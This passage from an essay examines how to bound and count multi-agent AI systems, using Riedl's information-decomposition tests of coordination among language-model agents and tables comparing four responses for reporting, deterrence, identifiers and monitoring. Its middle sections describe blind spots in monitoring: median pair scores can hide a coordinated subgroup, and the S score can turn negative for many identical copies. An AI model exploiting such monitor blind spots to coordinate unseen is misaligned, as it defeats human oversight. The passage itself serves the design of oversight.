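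Riedl also measured how well three agents together predict the group's next error. The result was close to zero with the plain prompt and with personas alone, and clearly positive when agents also had to think about the others (*p* = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). In that condition, though, adding a third agent barely improved on the best pair's prediction. Riedl concludes that the coordination came from pairs of agents that responded to the same feedback. The groups' success rates didn't differ significantly between the three prompts.

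Riedl found similar signs of coordination with Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3, but the smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to coordinate. All the experiments used one simple game, and Riedl acknowledges that the measures are hard to estimate and may miss coordination among larger numbers of agents. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that researchers should use such tests before describing an AI team as more than the sum of its parts.

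Riedl decided in advance that there were ten agents in one group and scored only that group, so none of the tests identified a boundary. Finding a boundary would require scoring every possible subgroup and comparing the results. Ten agents form 1,013 subgroups of two or more, which is manageable, but 10,000 agents form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion sets of three. Many of the larger subgroups would differ by only one member.

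Riedl's method of combining the scores could also hide a smaller unit within the group. The pair and triplet measures use the median over all possible pairs or triplets. If seven of the ten agents coordinated closely and the other three acted independently, only 21 of the 45 pairs would be coordinated, so the median pair would show no coordination.

The formula for S has a different weakness. Riedl notes that shared information can make the score negative even when a group has real structure. Suppose ten copies always make identical guesses. Each copy predicts the group's next error as well as the whole group does, so S is the amount the group predicts minus ten times that amount. If the group predicts 0.5 bits, S is 0.5 − 5 = −4.5. A monitor who relied on S alone could overlook a thousand copies acting identically, which might be the most worrying case.

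Monitors can watch both each instance and the whole team, just as a bank watches individual accounts and groups of linked accounts, so they don't need a single count. The same event may set off alarms at both levels, but this does no harm unless someone adds the alarms together. Accepting many overlapping agents therefore works better for monitoring than for almost any other purpose. Differences between candidate agents that almost coincide matter only when monitors have to decide which files to read, and they can read any file that might contain evidence without first deciding whether it belongs to the agent.

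### The four responses compared

For near-coincident candidates, the count is nearly the same whatever it is for. In the 120-unit example, the responses give these results:

| Response | Count | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, indeterminate boundary | 1 | A tolerance and an overlap rule | When an order has to list the agent's exact parts |
| Many agents | 1,048,576 strictly, or 1 by almost-identity | A tolerance, and a threshold for almost-identity | When a rule gives something to each agent and people count strictly |
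| Boundary fixed by convention | 1 | An agreed list of parts, or an agreed tolerance | When two people use different conventions without knowing it |
| One exact boundary | 1, if an overlap rule holds | A fact that selects one candidate | When someone has to find the boundary |

For nested candidates, the count depends much more on the purpose of counting. The next table applies the responses to an orchestrator with three sub-agents, all of which clearly count as agents if instances do. It counts versions of the team that differ only in whether they include a shared file as one team.

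| Use | One agent or several, indeterminate | Many agents | Convention | Exact boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting the size of a system | One or four | Five | Four, if the report counts instances | One or four, if anyone can tell which |
| Deterring harm | One or four, so it is unclear whom to penalise | Five, with penalties possible for the team and its members | One, if the team has a single A-corp | One to four, depending on which instances share goals |
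| Issuing identifiers | One or four, so the issuer still has to choose | Five, with the members' identifiers linked to the team's | As many as the issuer decides | None until someone finds the boundary |
| Monitoring | One or four, so both levels need watching | Five, which covers both levels | One or four, depending on the level the monitor chooses | Unknown, because Riedl's tests don't find boundaries |
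| What it needs | A list of acceptable levels | A way to avoid adding the same thing twice | Someone with the authority to choose a level | Reliable evidence about goals or causes |
| Where it fails | When a rule requires one number | When people add up shares, fines or alarms | When the chosen unit doesn't match the way the instances behave | When the evidence is missing or ambiguous |
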